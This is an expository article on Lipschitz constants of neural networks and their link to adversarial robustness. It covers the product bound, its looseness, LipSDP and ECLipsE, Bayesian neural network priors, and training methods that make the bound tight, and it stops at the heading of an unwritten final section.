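# Lipschitz bounds on the average output of random neural networks, and what they show about adversarial robustness

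## Lipschitz constants, adversarial examples and networks with random weights

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a list of class probabilities, by passing it through layers of adjustable numbers called weights. The network's Lipschitz constant is the greatest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. Researchers study it largely because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that the network misclassifies them. When the constant is small, a slight alteration is less likely to change the classification.

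The product bound is an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, obtained by multiplying the norms (a measure of size) of its weight matrices. Research on networks with random weights often studies the average output of many networks, and a similar bound uses the expected norms of the random matrices. The main application is Bayesian neural networks, which predict by averaging in this way.

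### The network and its sensitivity

A feed-forward network with $D$ weight matrices computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_D\,\phi(W_{D-1}\,\phi(\cdots\phi(W_1x+b_1)\cdots)+b_{D-1})+b_D\big).$$

The innermost part of the formula is the first layer, which multiplies the input by the matrix $W_1$, adds a vector $b_1$ (the bias) and applies the activation function $\phi$ to each entry. The next layer does the same to the result. The usual activation is ReLU, $\phi(z)=\max(0,z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer has no activation, so a network with $D$ matrices has $D-1$ activations. It outputs one score per class, the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$, and softmax converts these into probabilities, where class $c$ has probability $e^{z_c}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. The network predicts the class with the highest score, and the margin is the difference between that score and the second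 highest.

The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. This is the global constant. If the inequality only has to hold for pairs within some region, the smallest such $L$ is the local constant of that region, and it can be much lower. ReLU itself shows the difference: its global constant is 1, but among negative numbers its output never changes, so its local constant there is 0. In a deep network the gap can be large, and the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives this as a reason to study local constants when the aim is to rule out adversarial examples.

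Usage of the term varies. Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, call any $L$ that satisfies the inequality a Lipschitz constant, and the smallest one the "best" constant. It is safer to keep the name for the smallest value and call anything larger an upper bound, because an upper bound can fall while the network's true sensitivity stays the same. Computing the smallest value exactly is NP-hard, as Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for large networks in general.

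### Three norms of one matrix

Any Lipschitz constant depends on how one measures distance. The $\ell_2$ norm of a vector is its ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the size of its largest entry, ignoring sign. For a single linear layer, $x \mapsto Wx+b$, the bias cancels when one subtracts two outputs, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector in the chosen norm. *Parseval Networks* (2017), a paper on making networks more robust to adversarial examples, uses this fact layer by layer. The largest stretching factor is the operator norm of the matrix. Take

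$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ is the operator norm for Euclidean length. It equals the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $W^\top W$. Here $W^\top W$ has rows $(25, 20)$ and $(20, 25)$, and its eigenvalues are 45 and 5, so $\|W\|_2=\sqrt{45}\approx 6.71$. $W$ stretches the vector $(1,1)$ by exactly this factor, since it maps $(1,1)$, of length $\sqrt2$, to $(3,9)$, of length $\sqrt{90}$.

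The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, which here is $\sqrt{9+0+16+25}=\sqrt{50}\approx 7.07$. It is never smaller than the spectral norm, so it can replace the spectral norm in any upper bound, although it is not itself a stretching factor. It is also easier to compute because it doesn't require finding eigenvalues.

The $\ell_\infty$ operator norm $\|W\|_\infty$ is the largest row sum of absolute values. The row sums here are 3 and 9, so $\|W\|_\infty = 9$. The vector $(1,1)$ attains this norm too, since multiplying it by $W$ raises its largest entry from 1 to 9.

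The $\ell_\infty$ operator norm here, 9, is larger than the Frobenius norm, 7.07. The Frobenius norm bounds the spectral norm, but it bounds the $\ell_\infty$ operator norm only when multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the matrix. For a matrix with $n$ columns, $\|W\|_\infty\le\sqrt n\,\|W\|_2$, which here gives 9.49. The factor $\sqrt n$ is only about 1.41 for two columns, but it is 28 for the 784 columns that a small greyscale image requires.

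### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest perturbation, in $\ell_2$ length, that would make an image classifier output a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its legal range of 0 to 1. One of their networks misclassified only 1.64% of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square) made it misclassify every training image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel, about five times as strong, made it misclassify only 5% of them. The effect of a perturbation therefore depends on its direction as well as its size, and a Lipschitz constant bounds the effect in the worst direction.

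A test of robustness has to limit how much an attacker can change an image, because otherwise the attacker could replace it with another one. This limit is the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the length of the perturbation to $\varepsilon$, while an $\ell_\infty$ budget allows every pixel to change by up to $\varepsilon$. The two budgets are not interchangeable. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 allows an $\ell_2$ length of up to $0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8$, whereas the average perturbation in the experiment just described had a length of about 1.6. Dirksen and colleagues consider the $\ell_\infty$ case especially relevant for images because a small change to every pixel can be invisible to the eye.

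The standard way to measure robustness is to attack the network and count the inputs that it still classifies correctly, a share known as adversarial accuracy. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input a small step in a direction that raises the classifier's loss (its measure of error), and pulls it back inside the budget whenever it strays out:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal L(x^t,y))\big),$$

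where $\eta$ is the step size, $y$ the true label, $\mathcal L$ the loss and $\Pi$ the projection back into the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

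PGD is still routinely used, though *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) treats it as a diagnostic check alongside AutoAttack, a standardized suite of attacks. An attack can only find failures, so adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack. Ruling out every attack requires a proof. A certified radius is a distance within which a proof guarantees that no change to the input can alter the predicted class.

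### Where random weights come from

Networks start with random weights, which training then adjusts. These weights are commonly set by He initialization. In the variant that Dirksen and colleagues study, each weight in a hidden layer of $N$ neurons is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $2/N$. With this variance, a ReLU layer without biases preserves the squared length of its input on average, at any depth in the network. For an input $x$ and weight matrix $W$, each entry of $Wx$ has variance $2\|x\|_2^2/N$. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which halves the expected square to $\|x\|_2^2/N$ per neuron, and the $N$ neurons add up to $\|x\|_2^2$. Random networks are also tractable to analyze, because the mathematics of random matrices applies to them directly.

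In a Bayesian neural network the weights stay random after training. The modeller first chooses a prior, a distribution $p_0(\theta)$ over all the weights and biases $\theta$ that holds before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then combines it with the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each setting of the weights, to give the posterior:

$$p(\theta\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;p(\text{data}\mid\theta)\,p_0(\theta).$$

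The most common prior gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean zero and the same variance $\alpha^2$, the prior variance. Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, put its popularity down to convenience, and add that modellers typically let $\alpha$ shrink with the square root of the layer width. To classify a new input, a Bayesian network averages the outputs of all possible networks, weighted by the posterior:

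$$\bar f(x)=\int f(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\text{data})\,d\theta .$$

The average is over softmax probabilities, not logits. In practice, sampling approximates the integral. Each draw is an ordinary network whose weights are all sampled and then fixed, and the prediction is the mean output of a finite number of draws.

The exact posterior of a neural network cannot be computed in practice, so practitioners approximate it. The mean-field posterior gives every weight an independent Gaussian with its own mean and variance. It takes little computation but cannot represent correlations between weights, as Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) point out in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) produces samples that get closer to the exact posterior the longer it runs. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*,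 call HMC the "gold standard", though in practice it is limited to networks of a few hundred thousand parameters.

### Jensen's inequality for the square root

Random weights make every norm a random number, and its average, the expected norm $\mathbb E\|W\|$, is awkward to calculate because of the square root in the definition. Averages of squares are much easier. Jensen's inequality connects the two. For any random quantity $X$ that is never negative and has a finite average,

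$$\mathbb E\sqrt X\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb E X}.$$

Suppose $X$ is 1 or 9 with equal probability. The average of $\sqrt{X}$ is $(1+3)/2=2$. The average of $X$ is 5, and its square root is about 2.24.

The inequality holds because the variance of $\sqrt X$ is $\mathbb E X-(\mathbb E\sqrt X)^2$, and a variance cannot be negative. In the example, the variance is $5-4=1$. The two sides of the inequality are nearly equal when $\sqrt X$ varies little from one draw to the next, relative to its size.

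### One draw, the average draw and the expected output

When a network's weights are random, "the Lipschitz constant of the network" can refer to several different numbers. These can differ even for a network with a single weight. Let $f_w(x)=wx$, where $w$ is 3 or $-1$ with equal probability. The expected output is $\tfrac12(3x)+\tfrac12(-x)=x$.

| Quantity | Notation | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
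| Lipschitz constant of one draw | $\mathrm{Lip}(f_w)$ | 3 or 1, depending on the draw |
| Average of that constant over draws | $\mathbb E[\mathrm{Lip}(f_w)]$ | 2 |
| Lipschitz constant of the expected output | $\mathrm{Lip}(\mathbb E f_w)$ | 1 |

The expected output is the least sensitive because averaging the functions cancels slopes of opposite sign, whereas the Lipschitz constants of the separate draws are never negative and so cannot cancel. If $w$ were 3 or $-3$ with equal probability, every draw would have a constant of 3 and the expected output would be flat. In general, the constant of the expected output is at most the average constant of the draws, but a single draw may have a constant far larger than either.

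Bounds on the Lipschitz constant of a single random network and bounds on the constant of the average output apply to different systems. Dirksen and colleagues prove bounds for a single draw that hold with high probability, so their results apply to a freshly initialized network. Blaas and Roberts bound the constant of the expected output, which is the function a Bayesian network uses to classify. An attacker has to fool that same function. Feng and colleagues report the view among researchers on adversarial defences that an attack on a randomized classifier should target the loss of its expected prediction. A bound on the average gives no assurance about a single network sampled from the posterior and deployed on its own.

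### Can the prior make a network robust?

Blaas and Roberts, of the University of Oxford, note that three things determine how a Bayesian neural network classifies: its architecture, its data and its prior. They focus on the prior, because they take the data as given, which excludes adversarial training (adding attacked images to the training set), and others had already studied architecture at length. With the standard Gaussian prior and a fixed architecture, only the prior variance $\alpha^2$ can be adjusted.

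Their proposal works by reducing the weight norms. A smaller $\alpha^2$ keeps the weights nearer zero before training and, they argue, afterwards. Smaller norms reduce the upper bound on how fast the expected output can change, and an output that changes slowly should be harder to push across a class boundary. Cheng and colleagues instead changed the shape of the prior, replacing the Gaussian with Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors. Accuracy barely changed, but they kept the settings of each prior fixed throughout.

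The proposal succeeds trivially as $\alpha^2$ goes to zero, because the weights vanish and the network gives the same answer to every image, whatever the perturbation. Such a network is useless. The meaningful question is whether, at variances where a Bayesian network still classifies well, a choice of prior can make it more robust to attack through its effect on the weight norms.

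## Multiplying layer norms to bound one fixed network

The argument that small weight norms limit a network's sensitivity begins with one network whose weights are fixed. The product bound for such a network takes only a few lines to justify, but it is harder to judge how informative it is about the network's actual sensitivity.

### Deriving the bound

When two inputs pass through the network, each linear layer multiplies the distance between them by at most $\|W_k\|$, the operator norm of its weight matrix, because the bias cancels when the two outputs are subtracted.

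ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. It acts on each entry separately: two positive numbers stay the same distance apart, two negative numbers both become zero, and a positive and a negative number move closer. No entry of the difference between the vectors grows in size, so the length of the difference cannot grow, and the Lipschitz constant of ReLU is 1. Other common activations, such as tanh and the sigmoid, also have constants of at most 1.

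Composition multiplies these factors. If $g$ stretches distances by at most $a$ and $h$ by at most $b$, then

$$\|h(g(x))-h(g(x'))\|\le b\,\|g(x)-g(x')\|\le ab\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Applying this from the first layer to the last gives the product bound on the logits:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\prod_{k=1}^{D}\|W_k\|.$$

An activation with a Lipschitz constant other than 1 would multiply the bound by that constant at each of the $D-1$ places where it occurs. Softmax has a Lipschitz constant below 1 in Euclidean distance, so the same bound holds for the class probabilities. The derivation works with the spectral norm for Euclidean distances and with the $\ell_\infty$ operator norm for $\ell_\infty$ distances.

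Szegedy and colleagues published the bound in the 2013 paper that named adversarial examples. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) credit them with the bound in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* and know of no earlier one.

### Computing a spectral norm

The usual way to compute the spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ is power iteration. It starts from almost any vector $v$, replaces it with $W^\top Wv$, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round brings $v$ closer to the direction $W$ stretches most, so $\|Wv\|$ approaches $\|W\|_2$. For example, the matrix with rows $(3,0)$ and $(4,5)$ has spectral norm $\sqrt{45}\approx6.708$. Starting from $(1,0)$, the estimate is 5, then 6.672 after one round and 6.7078 after two. The estimates approach the norm from below, because $W$ stretches no vector by more than its norm. A guaranteed upper bound therefore has to allow for the remaining error.

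A convolutional layer applies a small set of weights, the kernel, at every position in an image. If the kernel is reshaped into a matrix with one row per output channel, the norm of that matrix measures only how far the layer can stretch a single patch of the image. Neighbouring patches overlap, so one pixel affects several outputs, and the layer can stretch the whole image by more than this norm.

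For example, in one dimension, the kernel $(1,1)$ replaces each pair of neighbouring numbers with their sum. As a matrix with one row, it has norm $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. But when applied to a long signal of ones, it outputs a 2 at every position, stretching the signal by a factor of nearly 2. A product that used 1.41 for this layer could be smaller than the network's true Lipschitz constant, so it would not be a reliable upper bound.

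The correct norm is that of the large matrix that maps the whole image to the whole output. In the MNIST networks that Scaman and Virmaux tested, the first layer has 800 kernel weights, but its full matrix has 4,608 rows and 784 columns. They avoid building this matrix by using power iteration, which needs only the product $M^\top Mx$ for a layer $f$ with matrix $M$. This product is the gradient of $\tfrac12\|f(x)-f(0)\|_2^2$, which standard deep learning software can compute from the layer itself.

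### How loose the bound is in practice

When a network has only two inputs, a fine grid search comes close to its true Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux used such a search to check the product bound on ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer, trained to fit a random smooth function.

| Layers | Product of Frobenius norms | Product of spectral norms | Constant found by grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
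| 4 | 648 | 33.0 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 4,283 | 134 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 22,341 | 295 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 7,343,800 | 19,248 | 17.1 |

The spectral product is 5 times too large at four layers and more than 1,100 times too large at ten. The functions' true constants rise less than threefold, so most of the product's growth with depth comes from the bound becoming looser. Frobenius norms are easier to average over random weights, but using them makes the bound about 380 times larger still at ten layers. For AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, the spectral product is $3.62\times10^7$, and nobody knew how far that was above the true constant.

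Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, collect looseness factors from earlier work that range from $10^2$ to more than $10^{20}$. They also prove that a single square layer, with its bias and activation, generally attains its bound. Looseness arises when a second matrix follows the activation, and it can have several causes.

### Layers that stretch in different directions

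The absolute value function has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it with two hidden neurons, as $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The weight matrices are

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each weight matrix has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. $W_2$ stretches a change in the hidden layer by its full $\sqrt2$ only if the outputs of the two hidden neurons change by equal amounts in the same direction. This never happens, because at most one of them is active for any $x$.

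Equality in any network similarly requires each activation layer to turn the direction in which one matrix stretches most into the direction that the next matrix stretches most. ReLU has limited ability to do this because it can only keep or delete each entry of a small change.

Scaman and Virmaux calculate how loose the product bound is when the two directions, $u$ and $v$, are independent and random. The sum of the products $u_iv_i$ is largest when the ReLUs keep only the positive ones, and in a wide layer this sum approaches $1/\pi\approx0.32$. A network with five matrices has four activation layers, so the product bound is about $\pi^4\approx100$ times too large. This calculation assumes that every matrix stretches one direction far more than all the others, and Scaman and Virmaux regard the resulting improvement as the best one can hope for.

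Their refined estimate, SeqLip, looks for the worst pattern of active neurons between each pair of neighbouring matrices. On the networks in the table, it lowered the product bound by factors of 1.5 to 8. For wide layers, SeqLip has to search for that pattern by gradient ascent, which can miss it. The result is then not a true upper bound, so Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) leave SeqLip out of their comparisons in *ECLipsE*.

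### Neurons that never switch on

A neuron is dead if its output is the same for every input. Kuang and colleagues give this example of two neurons in sequence:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x),\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y).$$

The product bound is $1000\times1000=10^6$. But $y$ is never negative, so the second neuron receives only zero or negative numbers and always outputs zero, which makes the true Lipschitz constant 0.

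In a larger network it can be hard to tell whether a neuron is dead. Kuang and colleagues describe a neuron with an outgoing weight of a million that responds only when the preceding neuron's value lies in a certain interval. If some input to the network produces such a value, the network's slope at that input is enormous; otherwise the neuron contributes nothing. To tell which is true, one has to work out which values the earlier layers can produce.

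### Biases that decide where the slopes fall

Biases cancel in the derivation, so the product bound does not depend on them, but they can determine how sensitive the network is. Suppose 100 hidden neurons all receive the input $x$ with weight 1, and their outgoing weights alternate between $-1$ and $1$. Both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt{100}=10$, so the product bound is 100 whatever the biases are.

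If every bias is 1, the neurons cancel in pairs and the output is constantly zero. Now give the neurons with negative outgoing weights a bias of 1 and the others a bias of $-1$. Each pair computes

$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),$$

which is flat below $-1$, falls with slope $-1$ between $-1$ and 1, and is flat again above 1. The 50 pairs add up to a slope of $-50$. Changing only the biases has moved the true constant from 0 to 50.

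Kuang and colleagues use this construction to show that the error can grow in proportion to the width of a layer. Since errors multiply from layer to layer, the total error can grow exponentially with depth.

### Rescaling that changes the weights but not the function

For any positive number $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. One can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$, divide its outgoing weights by $c$, and leave the network's output unchanged for every input. Doing this to the first neuron of the absolute value network gives

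$$|x|=\tfrac1c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(cx)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

and the product bound becomes

$$\sqrt{c^2+1}\,\sqrt{\tfrac1{c^2}+1}=c+\tfrac1c.$$

At $c=1$ this is 2, the smallest value rescaling can give. At $c=1000$ it is just over 1,000, and it grows without limit as $c$ does. Every ReLU network has versions that compute the same function but have arbitrarily large product bounds.

More elaborate rewritings can have equally large effects. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) compares several bounds on ReLU networks that approximate $x^2$ by stacking copies of one simple function. That function can be written with ReLUs in more than one way, and for one of these ways, all but one of the bounds grow exponentially, while the remaining bound grows linearly.

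This affects any inference from weights to sensitivity, including Blaas and Roberts's. Smaller weight norms lower the bound, but part of the drop may come only from better-balanced weights, which leave the function and its true sensitivity unchanged.

### What a network with a small product bound can compute

If the product bound overstates sensitivity, requiring the bound to be small might rule out useful functions. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) proved in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that this requirement does rule out useful functions for distances in the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

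Their proof follows the network's output along a straight line through the input space. They add the sizes of all the changes in the output's slope to the absolute slopes at the two ends of the line, and call the total the intrinsic variability. A function with constant slope $s$ has a total of $2|s|$. The absolute value function has a total of 4, because its slope changes by 2 and has absolute value 1 at each end.

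ReLU never increases this total, and a linear layer multiplies it by at most $\|W\|_\infty$. The inputs start with a total of at most 2, so the total for a network with product bound $k$ is at most $2k$. Any ReLU network computing $|x|$ therefore has an $\ell_\infty$ product bound of at least 2. The function $\sin x$ also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope never stops changing, so networks with any fixed product bound cannot approximate it arbitrarily well along the whole line.

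Huster and colleagues also found a limit in experiments, where they trained networks with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST and penalized the product of the layers' norms. A moderate penalty enlarged the region in which they could prove the classification stable. Increasing the penalty further reduced accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging the region. Adding layers helped little.

Yet the data allow far more robustness than this. For 95% of MNIST images, the nearest image of a different class is at least 4.06 away in Euclidean distance. A function with a Lipschitz constant of about 0.5 could separate these images and tolerate any perturbation shorter than 2.03. Huster and colleagues construct such a function from distances to the data points, though they expect it to do poorly on new images.

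They also extend their theorem to the spectral norm because they claim that $\|W\|_2\le\|W\|_\infty$. This inequality is false in general. For example, the $2\times1$ matrix $(1,1)^\top$ has an $\ell_\infty$ operator norm of 1 and a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$.

The conclusion fails as well. In *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks*, Goujon (2026) proved that ReLU networks in which every spectral norm is at most 1 can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 arbitrarily closely on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The proof checker Lean has verified the argument. Such a network cannot compute $|x|$ exactly, but it can approximate it arbitrarily closely on a bounded interval with a product bound of 1 instead of 2.

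Goujon's construction requires a large network. It holds the input and the desired output in one long vector and turns gradually from the first to the second in $J$ steps, each of which has to shrink the vector by a factor of $\cos(\pi/2J)$. With $J = 10$, the output keeps 88% of its proper size, and with $J = 100$, it keeps 99%. Each step is itself a network of many layers, and the theorem doesn't limit how many. It also doesn't show that training would find such a network. In the Euclidean case, then, networks can represent the functions, but ordinary networks of typical depth may do so inefficiently.

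### Why nobody computes the exact constant

For a ReLU network, the exact Lipschitz constant is the largest slope over all the patterns of active and inactive neurons that some input can produce. A network with $n$ hidden neurons can have up to $2^n$ patterns. Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding the constant is NP-hard even with two weight matrices, because any efficient method would also solve the classic hard problem of maximizing a sum of squares by choosing numbers between 0 and 1.

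Even approximating the Lipschitz constant closely is hard. Li, Liu and You (2026), in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, show that it is NP-hard to guarantee an estimate within a factor smaller than 22/21, or about 5%, even for networks with a single input and a single output, provided that they can be deep. Their proof stacks $n$ tent-shaped functions, which fold the interval from 0 to 1 into $2^n$ pieces. Each piece represents one assignment of true or false to $n$ variables in a logic problem, and the steepest piece corresponds to the best assignment.

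These are results about the worst case. They leave room for methods that give useful upper bounds on particular networks.

### Tighter bounds from semidefinite programming

The product bound uses only one property of ReLU, that it never increases a distance. But ReLU's output also never falls when its input rises. LipSDP, the method that Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, uses both properties.

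Let $\Delta v_i$ be the change in the input of hidden neuron $i$ between two inputs to the network, and $\Delta\phi_i$ the change in that neuron's output. ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1, so

$$\Delta\phi_i\,(\Delta v_i-\Delta\phi_i)\ge0.$$

For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP assigns every neuron a multiplier $t_i\ge0$ and looks for the smallest $\rho$ for which

$$\rho\,\|\Delta x\|_2^2-\|W_2\Delta\phi\|_2^2\;\ge\;2\sum_i t_i\,\Delta\phi_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta\phi_i)$$

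holds for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta\phi$, with $\Delta v=W_1\Delta x$. In the actual network the right-hand side is never negative. The left-hand side cannot be negative either, so the output changes by at most $\sqrt\rho$ times as much as the input. Both sides are quadratic, which turns the condition into a requirement that a certain matrix have no negative eigenvalues. Minimizing $\rho$ under such a requirement is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem for which reliable algorithms exist.

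With one input, one hidden layer and one output, both bounds depend only on the product of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. The product bound after the best possible rescaling is the sum of the absolute values of these products. LipSDP adds up the positive and negative products separately and returns the larger total in absolute value. The table applies these formulas to the examples above and to $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$. They don't cover the dead neuron, which has two activations in sequence, but its bounds are easy to find directly.

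| Network | Product bound | After best rescaling | LipSDP | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute value, one neuron rescaled by 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ | 5.1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 neurons, alternating biases | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 neurons, equal biases | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Dead neuron | $10^6$ | $10^6$ | $10^6$ | 0 |

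LipSDP removes the effect of rescaling and some of the effect of misaligned layers. It does not remove the effect of the dead neuron, and it returns the same bound for both sets of biases because its calculation does not use them.

Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, because all the multipliers appear in one matrix that grows with the whole network. For $n$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani put the computation at the order of $n^4m^4$. Their method, ECLipsE, splits the large matrix condition into a chain of small ones. It starts with ordinary squared length at the input and constructs a new measure of distance for each layer, chosen so that the distance between two inputs never grows from one layer to the next. It converts back to ordinary length only at the output, so it does not multiply layer norms.

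The split loses no accuracy, but choosing the multipliers one layer at a time, instead of all together, loses a little. The amount of computation falls to the order of $nm^4$, or $nm^3$ for a faster version that replaces each small optimization with a formula. The faster version handled a network of 50 layers with 1,000 neurons each in under 16 seconds.

Xu and Sivaranjani also warn that one of the three published variants of LipSDP is invalid, because other researchers have found a network whose true Lipschitz constant exceeds that variant's estimate. The other two variants, which use one multiplier per neuron or one per layer, are valid.

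On a small trained network, the gain over the product bound can be modest. Kuang and colleagues trained a ReLU classifier on MNIST with three weight matrices and 100 neurons per hidden layer. The product bound was 26.78. Searching for the best rescaling lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, while ECLipsE reached 17.88 in just under five minutes. Rescaling alone therefore achieved more than half of ECLipsE's improvement. The network's true constant is unknown, so 17.88 may still be far too high.

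Recent work tries to use the information that these methods discard. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) restricts the inputs to a region and gives each neuron its own slope limits there. A neuron that stays inactive throughout the region then contributes nothing to the bound, which accounts for dead neurons and biases at least locally. On small enough regions, the bounds approach the slope found by differentiating the network directly. Kuang and colleagues point out that on large regions, the estimated range of each neuron becomes too wide to help. They add that *Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation* (Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler, 2026) addresses some of the same causes of looseness globally, by wrapping an exponential-time algorithm around a semidefinite program.

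### Training a network to make its bound tight

All of these methods try to find a tighter bound for a network that is already trained. Kuang and colleagues instead keep the product bound and train the network so that the bound becomes informative. They reason that a large network can represent nearly the same function with many different weights, so penalizing the bound during training can lead to weights for which it is tight.

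They prove this for a simplified case, a deep network without activations that must reproduce its input. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, which is also the smallest possible product of its layers' norms. The product equals 1 exactly when every matrix stretches all directions equally. For networks with activations, they report experiments but don't prove a similar theorem.

Their design also replaces ReLU. Each neuron with input $z$ outputs both $\cos z$ and $\sin z$. The slopes of these are $-\sin z$ and $\cos z$, whose squares always add up to 1, so the activation preserves the length of any small change and no neuron can go dead. Biases become unnecessary because

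$$w\sin(z+b)=(w\sin b)\cos z+(w\cos b)\sin z.$$

The bias becomes part of the weights, so the norms include it. If two neurons cancel, their combined weights are zero and the bound falls accordingly. Each neuron also has a trainable scale that changes the function but not the bound.

Training minimizes the usual loss plus $\mu$ times the product bound. Every 200 steps the algorithm multiplies $\mu$ by the ratio of the current bound to the target, so $\mu$ grows while the bound is above the target and shrinks when it is below. Kuang and colleagues call the combination Quadrature-EMM. For comparison, they also applied the penalty to an ordinary ReLU network and called that ReLU-EMM.

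The four rival designs satisfy the target bound automatically. Sandwich layers always meet the LipSDP condition. AOL rescales the columns of each weight matrix so that the layer cannot increase distances. In CPL and SLL, each layer adds a correction to its input in a form that cannot increase distances, and SLL is the more flexible of the two. Kuang and colleagues trained all six on MNIST at ten target bounds between 10 and 100 and compared the training loss. Some of their results follow, with lower numbers better.

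| Target bound | Sandwich | AOL | CPL | SLL | ReLU-EMM | Quadrature-EMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4.4\times10^{-4}$ | $1.7\times10^{-2}$ | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | $4.0\times10^{-4}$ | $3.3\times10^{-3}$ | $5.5\times10^{-4}$ |
| 12.9 | $1.4\times10^{-4}$ | $9.5\times10^{-3}$ | $9.8\times10^{-5}$ | $1.3\times10^{-4}$ | $1.1\times10^{-3}$ | $1.5\times10^{-4}$ |
| 16.7 | $4.2\times10^{-5}$ | $4.6\times10^{-3}$ | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ | $4.8\times10^{-5}$ | $3.2\times10^{-4}$ | $3.7\times10^{-5}$ |
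| 21.5 | $9.9\times10^{-6}$ | $2.1\times10^{-3}$ | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ | $2.6\times10^{-5}$ | $8.4\times10^{-5}$ | $9.0\times10^{-6}$ |
| 59.9 | $1.9\times10^{-7}$ | $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | $1.3\times10^{-6}$ | $7.0\times10^{-6}$ | $1.8\times10^{-7}$ | $3.2\times10^{-8}$ |
| 100 | $2.1\times10^{-8}$ | $5.5\times10^{-6}$ | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ | $2.4\times10^{-6}$ | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ | $8.4\times10^{-9}$ |

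Quadrature-EMM has the lowest loss at the seven targets from 21.5 upwards. CPL has the lowest loss at the three strictest targets, 10, 12.9 and 16.7. Quadrature-EMM comes fourth at 10 and 12.9, behind CPL, SLL and Sandwich, and second at 16.7.

The ReLU results are more relevant to Bayesian networks, which commonly use ReLU. With the penalty alone, an ordinary ReLU network beats all four rival designs at targets of 59.9 and above. At a target of 10, its loss is about eleven times that of CPL, and only AOL does worse. Penalizing the product bound can therefore work well for ReLU when the target is loose, but the choice of activation matters a great deal when the target is strict.

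In a second experiment, networks compressed and reconstructed MNIST images under a bound of 1, in a norm learned separately for each network. Quadrature-EMM's training error was 12–24% lower than that of principal component analysis, the standard linear method, while the penalized ReLU network never beat the linear method.

The networks in the classification experiment differed in training loss but hardly in test accuracy, which was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every design at every target. On MNIST, at least, reducing the permitted product bound tenfold lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

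## From one network to the average of many

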